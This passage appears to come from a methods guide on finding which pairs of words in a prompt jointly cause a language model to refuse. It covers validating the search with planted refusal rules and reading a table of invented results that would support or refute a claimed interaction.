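The experimenter then runs the search on 40-word prompts that contain the planted words and counts how often the planted pair ranks first among the 780 pairs. Running the same search on the model before the extra training shows how often the pair ranks first by chance. Varying the distance between the words and the strength of the rule makes the test more realistic. For example, a weaker rule might make the model refuse only 30 per cent of requests with both words, which gives an interaction of about 0.30.

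Two versions of this test take less work. A short program that returns 1 when both words are present can replace the model, but this tests only the estimator, not the masking or the scoring of answers. Another option is to instruct the model in the system prompt to refuse any message that contains both words. This works even with a commercial model, though the model may not follow the instruction exactly.

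Planted rules are probably cleaner than anything a model learns from real safety data, so a search isn't worth using on real refusals unless it can find them. Even then, it may miss weak or irregular pairs.

### Results that would refute the claim

The claim was that "kill" and "neighbour" have an interaction of at least 0.20. The results below, for fresh sentences, are again invented.

| Mean double difference | 95% interval | What follows |
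|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.76 | The result supports the claim. |
| 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.19 | The words interact, but less than claimed. |
| 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.13 | The result refutes the claim. |
| −0.40 | −0.55 to −0.25 | The result refutes the claim and suggests redundancy. |
| 0.25 | −0.15 to 0.65 | The test was too small to decide. |

The last row is inconclusive, though it is easy to misreport as evidence against the claim. Its interval includes zero, so the interaction is not statistically significant, but it also includes 0.60. Only an interval entirely below 0.20 counts against the claim.

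The separate refusal rates in the grid show whether a claim failed because one of the words is enough by itself.

A claim about a pair of words can also fail by leaving out a third part of the prompt. Suppose the interaction is 0.80 in sentences with "my" and zero in sentences with "the villain's". The average might still pass, but the refusal would depend on at least three parts of the prompt. Adding the third part to the grid doubles the number of prompts and directly measures its effect on the double difference.
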